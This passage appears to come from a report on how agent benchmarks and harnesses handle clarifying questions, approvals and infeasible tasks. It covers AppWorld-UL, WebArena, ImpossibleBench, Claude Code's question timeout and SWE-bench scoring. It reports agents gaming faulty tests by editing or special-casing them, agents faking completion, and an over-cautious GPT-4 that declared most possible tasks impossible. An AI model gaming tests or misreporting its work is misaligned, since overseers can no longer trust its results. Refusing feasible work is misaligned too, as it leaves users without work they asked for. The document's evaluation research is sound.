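The distortion is worse for a rate. If an agent asks about returns in 20 of 100 runs and saves a file in every run, a mixed log will record it as consulting the user in 100% of runs in Manual mode and 20% in `bypassPermissions` mode. A reader who didn't know the modes would conclude that one agent was five times as careful as the other.

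Recording the tool's name fixes most of this, but it doesn't separate approval requests from clarification questions. If an agent uses AskUserQuestion to ask "May I replace the old report?", the log entry will have the same name as the question about returns, so a person or a classifier has to read the text to tell them apart. This matters because agents can be good at one and poor at the other. Huang and colleagues found in AM-Bench that agents rarely ask about unclear constraints, which often concern what the agent may do.

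A permission prompt can also resolve a question that the agent never asked. Suppose the agent picks the first file without asking and calls a script to total it. In Manual mode, the manager notices the file name in the command and refuses with the message "use the second file". The callback can return this message to the model with the refusal. The agent then gets credit for a correct report, although it would have produced the wrong report in `bypassPermissions` mode.

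### AppWorld-UL

The 516 tasks of AppWorld-UL include clarification, infeasibility and approval in one benchmark. Chen and colleagues built it by altering tasks from AppWorld, a simulated environment with nine everyday applications, among them versions of Amazon, Spotify and Gmail, and more than 475 functions that an agent can call. The original tasks were solvable without a user. The alterations, which took about six hours each to design and check, introduce a known gap:

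- For an underspecified task, they remove a detail or add a rival option. The user asks the agent to attach "a workout-related note", and the account holds two.
- For an infeasible task, they make the request impossible. The user wants an email forwarded to an address that doesn't exist, and the mail application returns an error.
- For a task that needs confirmation, they create a condition under which the user wants to be consulted. A brother has sent money for some shopping, the amount doesn't match the total, and the user has said to check if that happens.

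Chen and colleagues altered each of 34 scenarios in all three ways, making several versions of each alteration, for 306 tasks in total. Another 210 tasks combine two or three alterations. In the published examples of confirmation tasks, the instruction itself tells the agent when to check, so these tasks mainly test whether the agent notices that the condition holds. Some also overlap with clarification. In one, the agent has to find out which coworker the user forgot to invite, and is expected to ask "Is it this person?" about each candidate.

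The agent reaches the user by calling an ask tool, `supervisor.message`. A language model plays the user, with a list of question-answer pairs for each task. If the agent's message matches a listed question, the simulated user gives the listed answer in its own words. Otherwise, it tells the agent to decide for itself or ask something else. One task about a coffee maker lists a question that the agent should not ask, because the condition for confirmation doesn't hold. If the agent asks it anyway, the simulated user replies that there was no need.

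The plain completion score is the share of tasks where the final state of the applications passes every test. The interactive score also requires the agent to have asked every question on the list, so an agent that guesses the right note gets credit for the task only in the plain score. Extra questions don't lower the score, because Chen and colleagues didn't want to punish reasonable questions they hadn't foreseen.

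They used two harnesses. The code agent writes Python programs that call the applications, and the function-calling agent uses the model's built-in format for tool calls. They report results for GLM 5.1 only with the code agent. The table gives interactive scores, in per cent:

| Model and harness | Infeasible | Underspecified | Confirmation | Combined | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, code | 61.8 | 50.0 | 60.8 | 35.7 | 48.6 |
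| Claude Opus 4.7, function calls | 25.5 | 33.3 | 36.3 | 20.9 | 27.3 |
| GPT-5.5, code | 61.8 | 38.2 | 58.8 | 25.7 | 41.8 |
| GLM 5.1, code | 51.0 | 36.3 | 66.7 | 20.9 | 38.9 |

Claude Opus 4.7 in the code harness did best overall, with 48.6%, and also led on the combined tasks, with 35.7%. It completed every version of only 30.2% of scenarios.

The harness mattered more than the choice between the leading models. GPT-5.5 also fell from 41.8% with code to 24.2% with function calls. Part of the gap comes from how often the models ask the user when they need to. On infeasible tasks, Opus asked 81.4% of the needed questions with code but only 57.8% with function calls. On confirmation tasks, however, GPT-5.5 asked almost the same share with both (75.1% and 74.1%) but scored 58.8% with code and 36.3% with function calls, so most of that difference must come from the rest of the task.

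In both harnesses, the models were more likely to ask when a task was infeasible than when it was underspecified. GPT-5.5 with code asked 80.4% of the needed questions on infeasible tasks and 51.0% on underspecified ones, and every other configuration showed the same pattern. A likely reason is that an infeasible task often produces an error message, while finding two notes that both fit the request does not. The prompt asked for help with tasks "fully autonomously" but also told the code agent to ask rather than make assumptions. An agent without that instruction might well ask less.

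### What the user's answers are worth

Chen and colleagues also ran GPT-5.5 in the code harness with a user who refused to give any information, and again with all the listed answers in the prompt from the start:

| Condition | Infeasible | Underspecified | Confirmation | Combined | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User withholds answers | 8.8 | 24.5 | 22.6 | 4.3 | 12.8 |
| Default: agent must ask | 61.8 | 38.2 | 58.8 | 25.7 | 41.8 |
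| Agent knows the answers from the start | 80.4 | 83.3 | 76.5 | 75.2 | 78.1 |

The first and last rows use the plain completion score, because requiring the agent to ask makes no sense there, and the middle row uses the interactive score. The plain score is never lower than the interactive score, so the default run would have scored at least 41.8% on it. If all three rows are compared on the plain score, getting answers raises the agent's score by at least 29 points, and having to ask for them lowers it by at most about 36.

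Even on the original tasks the agent reached only 85.3%, so a small part of the remaining failure is unrelated to users. The agent reached 24.5% on underspecified tasks without any answers, which looks like luck, since a guess between two notes is right half the time. Asking also went worst on this type of task, where the agent reached 38.2% by default and 83.3% when it already knew the answer.

Some agents failed because they never noticed the problem. Others noticed it but invented a solution, or asked so vaguely that the user couldn't help. Others got a good answer but then forgot an earlier requirement of the task. Agents that asked several questions in one step sometimes matched the replies to the wrong questions.

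The simulated user was fairly reliable. Chen and colleagues read 312 of its replies to GPT-5.5 on the single-alteration tasks and judged 4 to be wrong. When they changed the model that plays the user, the agent scored 39.2% with GPT-4.1, 41.8% with GPT-5.5 and 44.5% with GPT-5. They regard these scores as stable, but the 5.3-point spread is larger than the 2.9-point gap between GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.1 in the main results, so small differences in the ranking are weak evidence that one model is better than another.

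### Declaring a task impossible

When an agent in AppWorld-UL reports that a task cannot be done, the user replies. For example, a user who gave the wrong email address supplies another, and the agent has to finish the revised task. Earlier benchmarks had no user, so the report ended the run and was the correct answer.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, tested agents on 812 tasks on working copies of shopping, forum and software sites. A few tasks were impossible, such as finding the contact number of a shop whose site doesn't give one. The reference answer for these is "N/A", and the agent has to stop and say something equivalent. The prompt included a hint that the agent should stop if it believed the task was impossible. Zhou and colleagues then removed the hint and ran GPT-4 again. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

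| GPT-4 | Impossible tasks recognised (of 36) | Possible tasks completed (of 776) | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the hint | 28 | 67 | 95 (11.7%) |
| Without the hint | 16 | 101 | 117 (14.4%) |

Adding a one-sentence hint to the prompt, inviting the agent to give up on impossible tasks, led to 12 more correct reports of impossibility but 34 fewer completed tasks. With the hint, GPT-4 reported 54.9% of the possible tasks as impossible. Agents have since become far more capable. On *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a harder test in the same line, coding agents failed 633 of 1,500 runs, and more than half of those failures still earned partial credit. But any prompt that invites an agent to give up involves the same trade-off between correct reports and completed tasks.

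*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lets an agent declare a task infeasible. The benchmark has an agent operate a desktop computer with mouse and keyboard, and adds the special actions WAIT, DONE and FAIL. The agent chooses FAIL when it considers the task infeasible. Of the 369 tasks, 30 are infeasible, mostly because real users had asked for features that the software had dropped or never had. An agent scores on these only by choosing FAIL, so one that chose FAIL at once on every task would have scored 8.1%, more than 21 of the 26 configurations tested in the paper. To show whether an agent can tell feasible tasks from infeasible ones, a benchmark needs plenty of feasible tasks and ideally a separate score for each kind.

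Different harnesses can give agents different ways to report infeasibility on the same tasks. *WebNavigator* (2026) compares the actions of five web-agent systems. BrowserGym, a widely used harness for web tasks, has a dedicated action for reporting infeasible instructions, while the original WebArena harness has none. In the harness of *CURA* (2026), a system for raising alarms about computer-use agents, the planning model can fill in a field called `infeasible_reason` if the task seems impossible. A second agent still tries the plan and confirms that the task is impossible only if the attempt can't succeed. This should reduce how often agents give up too early, as they did with WebArena's hint, but it uses up steps on impossible tasks.

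When agents have no clear way to report that a task cannot be done, and sometimes even when they have one, they pretend to complete it. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) describes agents that invent interface elements, fill in the wrong fields, skip the impossible step or announce success too early.

Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, tested the problem on a larger scale by removing tools. They had three models solve existing tasks and noted which tools appeared in every successful run. Removing those tools should make the task impossible, and people who checked a sample of 283 tasks agreed in over 94% of cases. Nine models then had to judge whether each of the 1,036 resulting tasks was feasible before starting, and answer STOP if a necessary tool was missing. GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate of wrongly carrying on, at 23.5% of tasks, while a small Qwen model did so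 in 73.9%. Splitting the work between a planning agent and an executing agent cut the average rate from 54.6% to 17.5%.

A model that rarely carries on wrongly may also stop on tasks that can be done, as GPT-4 did in WebArena. The two models with the lowest rates of wrongly carrying on, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, also completed the fewest of the original, solvable tasks. They may be better at spotting missing tools, or they may stop more readily.

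A permission setting can have the same effect as removing a tool. If the manager's company runs Codex with a read-only sandbox and the approval policy `never`, the sales agent can read all three files but cannot save a report. If it honestly reports that it couldn't write the file, someone who reads only that message might think the agent gave up too easily.

### A way out of faulty tests

Cheating is easier on programming tasks than on most web tasks because the agent can often see the tests that will grade its work. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often models cheat by changing the tests in existing programming tasks so that they contradict the instructions. In one version, a single expected value changes, so that a function that should return 2 passes only if it returns 3. In another, a test requires two different outputs for the same input. An agent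 can pass only by violating the specification, for instance by editing the test file or by writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected output. The pass rate is therefore the rate of cheating, and the ideal score is zero.

For the larger set of 349 repairs to real software projects, the prompt told the model to stop if it found a faulty test. GPT-5 still cheated on 54% of the tasks with contradictory tests, and on 66% with a looser prompt. The harness did little to help the model follow the instruction, because it required a fixed number of turns and returned the list of failing tests after each failed submission, up to ten times.

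Zhong and colleagues then told the model to submit the text `flag_for_human_intervention` if it found an error in the task. The harness ended the run as soon as the model submitted this text. Cheating fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for OpenAI's o3. The 45-point drop for GPT-5 was much larger than the 12-point drop from the stricter prompt wording. Performance on the original, solvable tasks fell relatively little.

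Despite its name, the flag does not reach a human. It is a piece of text that always ends the run and returns no reply, so it works as a report that the task cannot be done, not as a question channel. The experiment can't show why the flag works. It may have helped by giving the model a legitimate way to stop, or the second instruction about faulty tasks may have had more effect than the first. Ending the run also removes later chances to cheat after a failed submission.

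The effect of the exit varied a good deal between models. In the standard harness, Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% of these tasks, slightly less than GPT-5. Adding the exit, a single permitted string, changed Opus 4.1's behaviour much less than GPT-5's, so Opus 4.1 then cheated more often.

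## Who answers: people, simulated users, automatic replies or no one

The `flag_for_human_intervention` string in ImpossibleBench never reached a human, and an ask tool can have the same defect. Its description promises the model a user, but the harness determines what comes back. Suppose the sales agent asks "How should the report treat returned goods?" with the same model, tool and wording each time, and only the other end of the channel changes:

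| At the other end | What the model reads next |
|---|---|
| The manager | "Deduct on return" |
| No one, and the question blocks | Nothing, because the run stands still |
| No one, and the question has a timeout | A notice that nobody replied, usually with advice to use its own judgment |
| An automatic reply | A fixed text, the same for every question |
| A simulated user | An answer in ordinary language, drawn from a brief, a script or a list |

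The model receives only the text that the harness adds to the context, so it can't see where that text came from. It will normally treat the text as the user's answer unless the wording shows otherwise.

### A person

A blocking question pauses the agent until the manager answers. Unless the harness records the time along with the answer, the model's context is the same whether the manager took five seconds or five hours. Files can change during the wait, so if a colleague corrected the second file overnight, the agent will write the report from yesterday's figures unless it opens the file again.

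With Codex's non-blocking tool, the answer may arrive dozens of tool results after the question, and the model then has to connect the two.

If the manager has gone home for the night, the developer can use Anthropic's deferral feature. In the sales example, the agent asks at 23:10, a hook that runs before the tool call returns the decision `defer`, and the program stops. When the manager finds the question at 8:30 and picks an option, the developer's program resumes the session, and the model continues with the choice in its context. The developer also has to send an email or phone notification so that the manager knows there is a question.

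Even with a person present, the model may receive an answer the person never chose. In a Hacker News thread where Thariq, who built Anthropic's AskUserQuestion tool, answered users' complaints, several people reported that clicking the terminal window just to bring it forward had selected an option. Until November 2026, a hook in Anthropic's Cowork cloud sessions could also replace the user's answer before the model saw it, but the model now reads the original.

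### No one, and a clock

A blocking question stops the whole job if nobody is there to answer it. One user in the same discussion described leaving Claude Code to work for hours and coming back to find that it had asked a question early on and then waited. Thariq had heard similar complaints and tried a change to help.

Starting with Claude Code version 2.1.198, which Anthropic released on 1 July 2026, the harness sent the model an automatic reply if nobody answered a question within 60 seconds. nocode.tech's *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK* (2026), an opinion piece that draws on the developer Olaf Alders's study of the program's code, reproduces the text. The reply mentions that the user may be away and ends "Proceed using your best judgment based on the context so far." A countdown appeared only in the last 20 seconds, and until then the dialog looked like any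 other question. If the user answered one part of a multi-part question and then left, the harness sent the incomplete answer and the model guessed the rest.

Anthropic's official release notes, *v2.1.198*, don't mention the timer. They list a new notification for background sessions that need input, which is a milder fix for the same problem. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.198* (2026), a third-party summary, lists new environment variables for countdowns and timeouts when the user is away from the keyboard.

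On 2 July, Aleksey Nogin reported the behaviour on GitHub as issue 73125. Within an hour, another user posted an undocumented variable, `CLAUDE_AFK_TIMEOUT_MS`, that controlled the timer. The issue received 384 thumbs-up reactions and 143 comments. Timonweb's *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* remarked that choosing lunch had sometimes taken longer than the minute Claude Code now allowed. Version 2.1.199 came out while the issue was open, and its release notes again didn't mention the timer.

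Version 2.1.200 followed on 3 July. Anthropic's release notes said that question dialogs would "no longer auto-continue by default" and that users could opt into a timeout. The new setting, `askUserQuestionTimeout`, accepts "60s", "5m", "10m" or "never" (the default). Tsukuboshi (2026), in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout) for waiting for Claude Code*, points out that Claude Code reads it only from a user's personal settings, so a team can't impose a timeout through a shared project.

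The optional timer also works differently when it runs out. According to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.200 to v2.1.201 Major Updates* (2026), the harness adopts whichever option is selected in the dialog at that moment, rather than the one the model recommended. If the user has selected nothing, it adopts none. If the manager had moved to "Ignore them" while thinking and then gone to a meeting, the agent would use the first file. Unless the result also mentions the timeout, this is arguably worse for the model than the message in 2.1.198, which made clear that nobody had answered.

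Thariq apologised on Hacker News and agreed that the timer should have been optional and in the release notes. He explained that the tool was never meant as a safety gate, though some users had come to treat it as one. How much harm the timer could do depends on whether the tool is used that way. For the question about returns, a timeout risks a wrong report. If the agent uses the tool to ask for approval, a timeout leaves the decision to the agent that wanted to act. Permission prompts were exempt from the timer, so nocode.tech's headline about auto-approved actions overstates the case. But nocode.tech also argues that people who automate coding agents often turn permission prompts off, and a question such as "staging or production?" may then be the last check before a deployment.

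The episode also affects measurement because Claude Code updates itself. A researcher who ran unattended sessions on 30 June and again on 2 July could have seen runs that stalled the first time finish the second time, with the same model, prompt and ask tool. A researcher who counted only questions would have missed the change.

### Other clocks and other silences

In Codex, the model can set a time limit on its questions. *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?* (Mercer, 2026) describes an optional field of `request_user_input` called `autoResolutionMs`. If the model fills it in, the program showing the question may resolve it automatically after that many milliseconds. At the end of July, Codex had no setting to switch this off. Mercer's solution is to tell the model to omit the field and to use a hook that deletes it before the question reaches the user. Removing the ask tool is a cruder solution,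 and Codex may then guess, ask in plain text or stop.

OpenClaw gives users 15 minutes to answer a question by default, and the model can request anything from 30 seconds to an hour. If the time runs out, the tool returns the status `no_answer`, and the model has instructions to continue with its best judgment. The status lets the model distinguish a user who didn't answer from one who replied that they had no preference.

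For a time, the agent in the code editor Cursor couldn't tell whether a user had skipped a question or the question had closed by itself. Baillie (2026), in *`AskQuestion` tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay*, left questions open in eight tests. Each one closed by itself after 18 minutes to more than three hours, and the model received the same text as after a deliberate skip: "Questions skipped by the user, continue with the information you already have". In at least one case the question closed while Baillie was typing an answer. Cursor's staff traced the fault to dropped connections. From version 3.10, the question stays open, but Cursor did not add separate wording for a timeout.

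The opposite fault is a question that waits forever because nobody can answer it. Altimate-code, a coding agent with the same `question` tool as OpenCode, waits for a click in its terminal interface. If another program starts the agent, it has no terminal and no one can click. sahrizvi (2026) reports in *fix: auto-resolve question tool in non-interactive contexts* that the agent then shows no processor activity, log entries or errors until the parent program kills it.

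The fix that sahrizvi proposed checks for a terminal and answers automatically if there is none. It chooses an option containing a cautious word, such as "skip", "cancel" or "no". If there is no such option, it chooses the last one, because designers often put the safest choice at the end. The tool's result then begins with a notice that the run is non-interactive and the answers are automatic, instead of the usual "User has answered your questions".

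The rule does badly on the sales question. An automated reviewer noticed that the code looks for "no" anywhere in an option's text, even inside another word. "Ignore them" and "North leads" both contain it, so the harness would choose the first file. Without that bug, no option would match and the harness would take the last one, "Deduct from sale". The manager wanted the second file. Refusing is usually the cautious answer to an approval request, but none of the three ways of treating returns is safer than the others. The notice is the more useful half of the fix, because a model that knows its answer came from a default can state the treatment of returns as an assumption in the report.

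### An automatic reply

Evaluation scripts for unattended work often make no attempt to reach anyone. OpenHands is an open-source platform for coding agents. Its *Evaluation harness* explains that the platform executes commands and code directly, but sends the agent's messages and requests for clarification to a function that replies in the user's place. All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands, publishes the function from its scripts for SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software projects. Whatever the agent wrote, this function tells it to continue with "whatever approach you think is suitable", explains how to send the answer and exit once the task is solved, and ends with "YOU SHOULD NEVER ASK FOR HUMAN HELP." After three attempts to talk, the function also tells the agent that it can give up.

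Suppose the sales agent runs under this script and writes "Which of the three files should I use?" The reply arrives as a user message, so it looks to the model as if the manager has read the question and doesn't mind which file it uses. But the grader accepts only the figures from the second file. The reply does little harm when the task is fully specified, because the agent can find the answer to any sensible question in the repository. When the task is underspecified, the reply misleads the model about what the manager wants.

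The automatic reply also changes the rest of the run. An agent that has read the ban on asking has good reason not to ask again, so the number of questions per run is a poor measure of how much the agent would have asked. The share of runs with at least one question is less affected, because the agent writes its first question before it sees the reply. Transcripts also need careful reading because the script sends the same text to an agent that has finished and says so, which is why the text includes directions for exiting. An agent that announces "The report is done" may then go back to work on a report that needed nothing more.

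Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source evaluation framework, has a milder default. Its standard agent should finish by calling a submit tool. If the model writes a plain message instead, the harness adds a user message asking it to proceed to the next step using its "best judgement", and to call the submit tool if it believes the task is complete. This message doesn't forbid questions, but it doesn't answer the one the agent asked either, and the model could reasonably conclude that the manager has left the choice of file open. Unlike Claude Code's timeout, neither this message nor OpenHands' reply tells the model that nobody was there.

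Developers can replace Inspect's automatic reply with their own text or with a function that chooses the reply, and that function could call a second language model playing the user. OpenHands has used its own reply function in this way. *SWE Interact* describes a version of SWE-bench, configured as `fake_user`, in which GPT-4o plays the user. The agent can then ask a question in a plain message and get an answer instead of a reprimand.

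### A simulated user

Tau-bench, a 2024 benchmark of customer-service agents for a shop and an airline, uses a language model, originally GPT-4, to play the customer. The model receives a written brief about who the customer is, what they want and how they behave, then converses freely with the agent in plain messages until it judges that its goal is met. It is instructed to reveal only what the current step requires and not to make up details missing from the brief. At the end, a program compares the database with its expected final state.

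If the sales task worked like this, the brief would include the manager's wish to deduct returns in the quarter when they came back. The agent could ask about returns in any wording and would probably get a sensible reply. However, control over the replies would be loose, since the language model determines during each conversation how much of the brief to reveal in response to a question.

*REALCLI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) settles much more in advance. The benchmark has 101 command-line tasks, each in two modes. In one mode, the agent gets the full instructions at the start. In the other, it gets an opening request, and a scripted user holds the remaining instructions as "slices", giving some when the agent asks and volunteering others. The script also contains probes, which are interventions that start when the run reaches a certain state. In one probe, the user changes a requirement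 midway. In another, the user asks the agent to bundle up sensitive files as if this were routine. The timing of the user's actions depends on what the agent does, but the facts and the grading criteria stay fixed.

Results are harder to interpret when a scripted user volunteers parts of the instructions. If the script mentions the treatment of returns after the agent's first draft, an agent that never asked can still deliver the right report. Liu and colleagues tested 33 combinations of 11 models and three harnesses, and overall pass rates were about the same with the scripted user as with full instructions. The agents could have achieved this by asking good questions or by waiting for the user to volunteer the information.

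Liu and colleagues therefore score collaboration separately from task success. A checklist for each scenario requires every item to be right, and a scenario counts as passed only if the agent passes it in at least 75% of the tasks where it occurs. An agent that manages 70% gets the same zero as one that never succeeds. The scores for the scenarios combine into a collaboration score S, which the benchmark multiplies by the task success rate R:

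J = R × S

An agent that completes 60% of tasks with a collaboration score of 0.5 has a joint score of 30%. The best configuration reached 37.6%. Agents were weakest at taking new direction, at being candid about risks and limits, and at leaving risky decisions to the user.

*VISTA* (Lu, Shea and colleagues, 2026) gives each simulated customer a profile, a goal and a limited body of domain knowledge, such as a product catalogue or a page of frequently asked questions. The customer can also search for information, recall its own preferences or click through the website. A simulated manager built this way could look up the company's rule on returns before answering if it was unsure, as a real manager might.

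VISTA is mainly a toolkit for judging the user simulator. Lu and colleagues ran it on a shopping assistant and a help desk for an education platform, with GPT-5.4 and a smaller Qwen model playing the customers. They measured how varied the agents' tool calls were, because a customer who makes only routine requests exposes few weaknesses. To assess realism, they had a language model judge whether each of the simulated customer's lines fitted its profile, goal and knowledge. This tests consistency, but a consistent customer may still be unlike a person. Real managers, for example, forget what they asked for last week and sometimes answer a different question from the one they were asked.

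### Leakage and deflection

A simulated user leaks information when it tells the agent more than the agent asked for. Suppose the sales agent writes "Anything else I should know?" A busy manager would probably say no. A language model with the brief in its context may reply that returns should be deducted in the quarter when they came back. This is the one fact the task is testing, and the agent gets it without having thought to ask about returns.

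Fixed lists of answers reduce leakage but encourage deflection, where the user answers a reasonable question with "decide it yourself". AppWorld-UL's simulated user does this whenever a question matches nothing on its list. For example, the list might cover how to treat returns, but the agent asks "Is the second file the current one?" A person would see that this amounts to the same question, but a matching procedure may not. The model is then told it can choose freely, much like after OpenHands' fixed reply, even though the user has a preference.

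An example with invented figures shows how much this can change a score. In 100 runs of the sales task, the agent asks a precise question in 40, a vague one in 20 and none in the other 40. It always gets the report right when it receives a usable answer, and otherwise picks a file at random.

| Simulated manager | Runs with a usable answer | Lucky guesses | Correct reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks the answer even to vague questions | 60 | 13 | 73 |
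| Answers precise questions only | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Answers precise questions, but deflects a quarter of them because of their wording | 30 | 23 | 53 |

The agent behaves identically in all three rows, asking something in 60% of runs, but its success rate varies by 20 points. The real effect can be much smaller when the list of answers stays fixed. In AppWorld-UL, for example, changing the model that simulates the user moved the score by 5.3 points. Scores can differ by more than that between benchmarks with different kinds of simulated user, so it is unsafe to compare one agent's score on one benchmark with another agent's score on the other.

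A simulated manager is also always available and replies at once. Questions don't interrupt its work or annoy it, so each one only adds one exchange. An agent that asks five questions where one would do can therefore score as well as an agent that asks just one, unless the benchmark limits the number of turns or penalizes questions.

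## How a question becomes a failure in autonomous benchmarks

Most benchmarks for autonomous work have no simulated manager to answer questions. Their graders check only the final state of the files or system, so an agent that asks about the three sales files and waits scores the same as one that never worked out how to open them.

### A question's path through SWE-bench

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,294 problems from 12 Python projects on GitHub. For each problem, the agent gets an issue, typically a bug report, and the code from before the developers fixed it. The agent has to produce a patch, a list of line changes. An evaluation program applies the patch and runs tests that the agent hasn't seen. Tests that failed before the developers' fix must now pass, and tests that already passed must still pass. The score is the percentage of problems on which every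 test passes.

Now suppose that an issue has three readings. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH*, a benchmark built around asking for help, give an example in which the specification wants epochs in version strings handled "appropriately". An epoch is a prefix that marks a change of numbering scheme, and the code could strip it, normalise it or delegate it to another component. Say that the hidden tests accept only stripping. An agent that asks could take this course:

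1. The agent reads the issue and the code, sees three workable strategies, and asks in a plain message which one the developers want.
2. Nobody replies. The harness treats the message as the end of the run, and no file has changed.
3. A script packs the agent's changes into a prediction. According to SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide*, a prediction has three fields: the problem's identifier, the model's name and the patch. The patch is empty, and there is no field for the agent's message.
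4. The evaluation program, whose code appears in SWE-bench's *Harness API*, finds the empty patch, adds the problem to a list of empty patches and moves on. It never runs the tests.
5. The leaderboard reports the percentage of problems resolved, and this one isn't among them.

The program's summary counts empty patches separately from "unresolved" problems, where the tests ran and failed. This distinguishes the agent that asked from one that wrote a bad fix. But the summary gives no reason for an empty patch, so a reader can't tell whether an agent asked a question, crashed, gave up or ran out of budget before changing anything. If the agent had edited one file before asking, the tests would have run and failed, and the summary would have counted its run with the ordinary wrong fixes. The headline score makes none of these distinctions. According to *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs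 in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026), the official protocol counts partial fixes, patches that break something else and missing patches as unsuccessful.

The harness may not let the run end at step 2. The SWE-bench leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of 500 problems, by default shows models running in mini-SWE-agent, which answers a plain message with a format reminder. According to *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (Gulati, 2025), the run then continues until the agent submits its work or reaches a cost or step limit. A model that keeps asking will reach the limit with an empty patch. A model that asks once and then picks a strategy has a one in three chance of passing, and its question is recorded only in the transcript.

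### The same question in Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line work such as compiling code or configuring a server. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists the four parts of a task: an instruction, a container (an isolated environment with its own files and programs), a set of tests and a reference solution. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks.

Its official evaluation harness is Harbor. According to Harbor's *Overview*, the harness starts the container, lets the agent work in it, and then runs the task's test script, which writes a number called the reward to a file. Harbor keeps the record of the agent's run separately, as a trajectory.

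For the sales task, a test script in this format would open the finished report and check that South leads with 460. If the agent asks "Which file should I use?" and stops, there is no report to open and the reward is 0, the same as for an agent that never found the folder. Harbor lets a script write several labelled values, so a task's designer could report questions separately, but the script examines the container and the question is in the trajectory.

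*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) reports a typical result. GPT-5.5, running in Terminus 2 on 36 of the tasks, passed 21, for a score of 58.33%. The score would be the same whether the other 15 failed because of wrong work, timeouts, unanswered questions or some mixture of these.

| What the agent did | SWE-bench summary | Terminal-Bench reward | Counts as a pass? |
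|---|---|---|---|
| Asked, then stopped without changing anything | Empty patch | 0 | No |
| Gave up without changing anything | Empty patch | 0 | No |
| Started work, then asked and stopped | Unresolved | 0 | No |
| Guessed the wrong reading | Unresolved | 0 | No |
| Guessed the right reading | Resolved | 1 | Yes |

### What a guess is worth

A hypothetical benchmark has 100 tasks, 20 of them ambiguous. Each ambiguous task has three equally likely readings, and only one passes the tests. Two agents complete any task once they have the right reading. When a task is ambiguous, one agent guesses and the other asks, gets no answer and stops.

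Guesser: 80 + 20 × 1/3 ≈ 86.7 passes

Asker: 80 + 20 × 0 = 80 passes

On average, the guesser gets about 6.7 more passes. The asker can't finish ahead, and it ties only if the guesser gets all 20 wrong, which happens about three times in 10,000. On a leaderboard, where a few points can separate neighbouring models, the asker would look like the weaker agent.

When no answer is available, a wrong guess and a question both score zero, so guessing has the higher expected score whenever a guess has any chance of passing. If A is the number of ambiguous tasks and p is the chance that a guess passes, an agent that guesses will pass, on average, A × p more tasks than one that asks.

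The size of the lead depends on p. If the agents pass only 60% of tasks even with the right reading, the lead falls from 6.7 passes to 4. If each ambiguous task has three gaps with three readings each, a guess succeeds one time in 27 and the lead is about 0.7. Trinh and colleagues keep p close to zero by accepting a task into HiL-Bench only if reference models without an ask tool pass it at most 5% of the time. On 20 such tasks, a guesser would expect at most one extra pass.

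Repeated attempts also change how much a model gains by guessing. Huang and colleagues distinguish between succeeding in at least one of three runs and succeeding in all three. If the guesses are independent, a model that guesses gains an average of 14.1 of the 20 ambiguous tasks when one success is enough, and 0.7 when all three runs must succeed. A model that always opens the first file gains 6.7 on either measure, because its three runs repeat the same guess.

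A model can also do better than chance if it saw the answer in training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a Django task whose tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which isn't explicitly specified in the task description. GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from Django's release notes. It solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

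Needless questions lower the score more than necessary ones. If the asker also stops to ask on 5 of the 80 clear tasks, it loses 5 certain passes and its score drops to 75. An end-state grader can't distinguish these 5 questions from the 20 reasonable ones. A harness with an automatic reply reduces both losses, because the agent can still guess after the reply.

### The case for counting a question as a failure

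Benchmark builders can give four reasons for scoring an agent zero when it asks a question: the task states everything the agent needs, the benchmark tests unattended work, a question hands work back to a person, and answering questions would make scores hard to compare. Each reason has some merit.

If the task is fully specified, an agent that asks has overlooked something, and a low score is fair. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 partly to meet this condition. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* nevertheless warns that some problems may still be ambiguous and mentions an earlier estimate of 5 to 10% errors. In 2026, OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers examining each. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions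 of 82 problems (59.4%). Those 82 make up 16% of the full set, which is above the earlier estimate, and the audit did not cover the other 362 problems.

The tests required one particular implementation in 35.5% of the audited problems and checked for behaviour missing from the description in 18.8%. In one problem, the task is to make a program read Python type hints when it draws diagrams, and the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The description doesn't include that name, so a correct solution with a differently named function fails.

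These flaws weaken the argument less than one might expect from the numbers, since a question would rarely have helped. An agent fixing the diagram program has no reason to ask what to name an internal function, and a developer would probably say that it didn't matter. Another problem describes one bug while its tests cover three, but the description looks complete to an agent. Like the company's unwritten rule about returns, these gaps are invisible to the agent. The tasks should be repaired or removed, however the benchmark handles questions. The audit does show that an agent's question or failure is poor evidence that it overlooked something.

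Newer benchmarks have the same problem. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. Some prompts omit requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that an agent could not reasonably infer. OpenAI attributes this partly to the tasks' origin in open-source projects, where issues come out of long exchanges between maintainers and contributors. The benchmark removed the question channel that the people who did the original work had.

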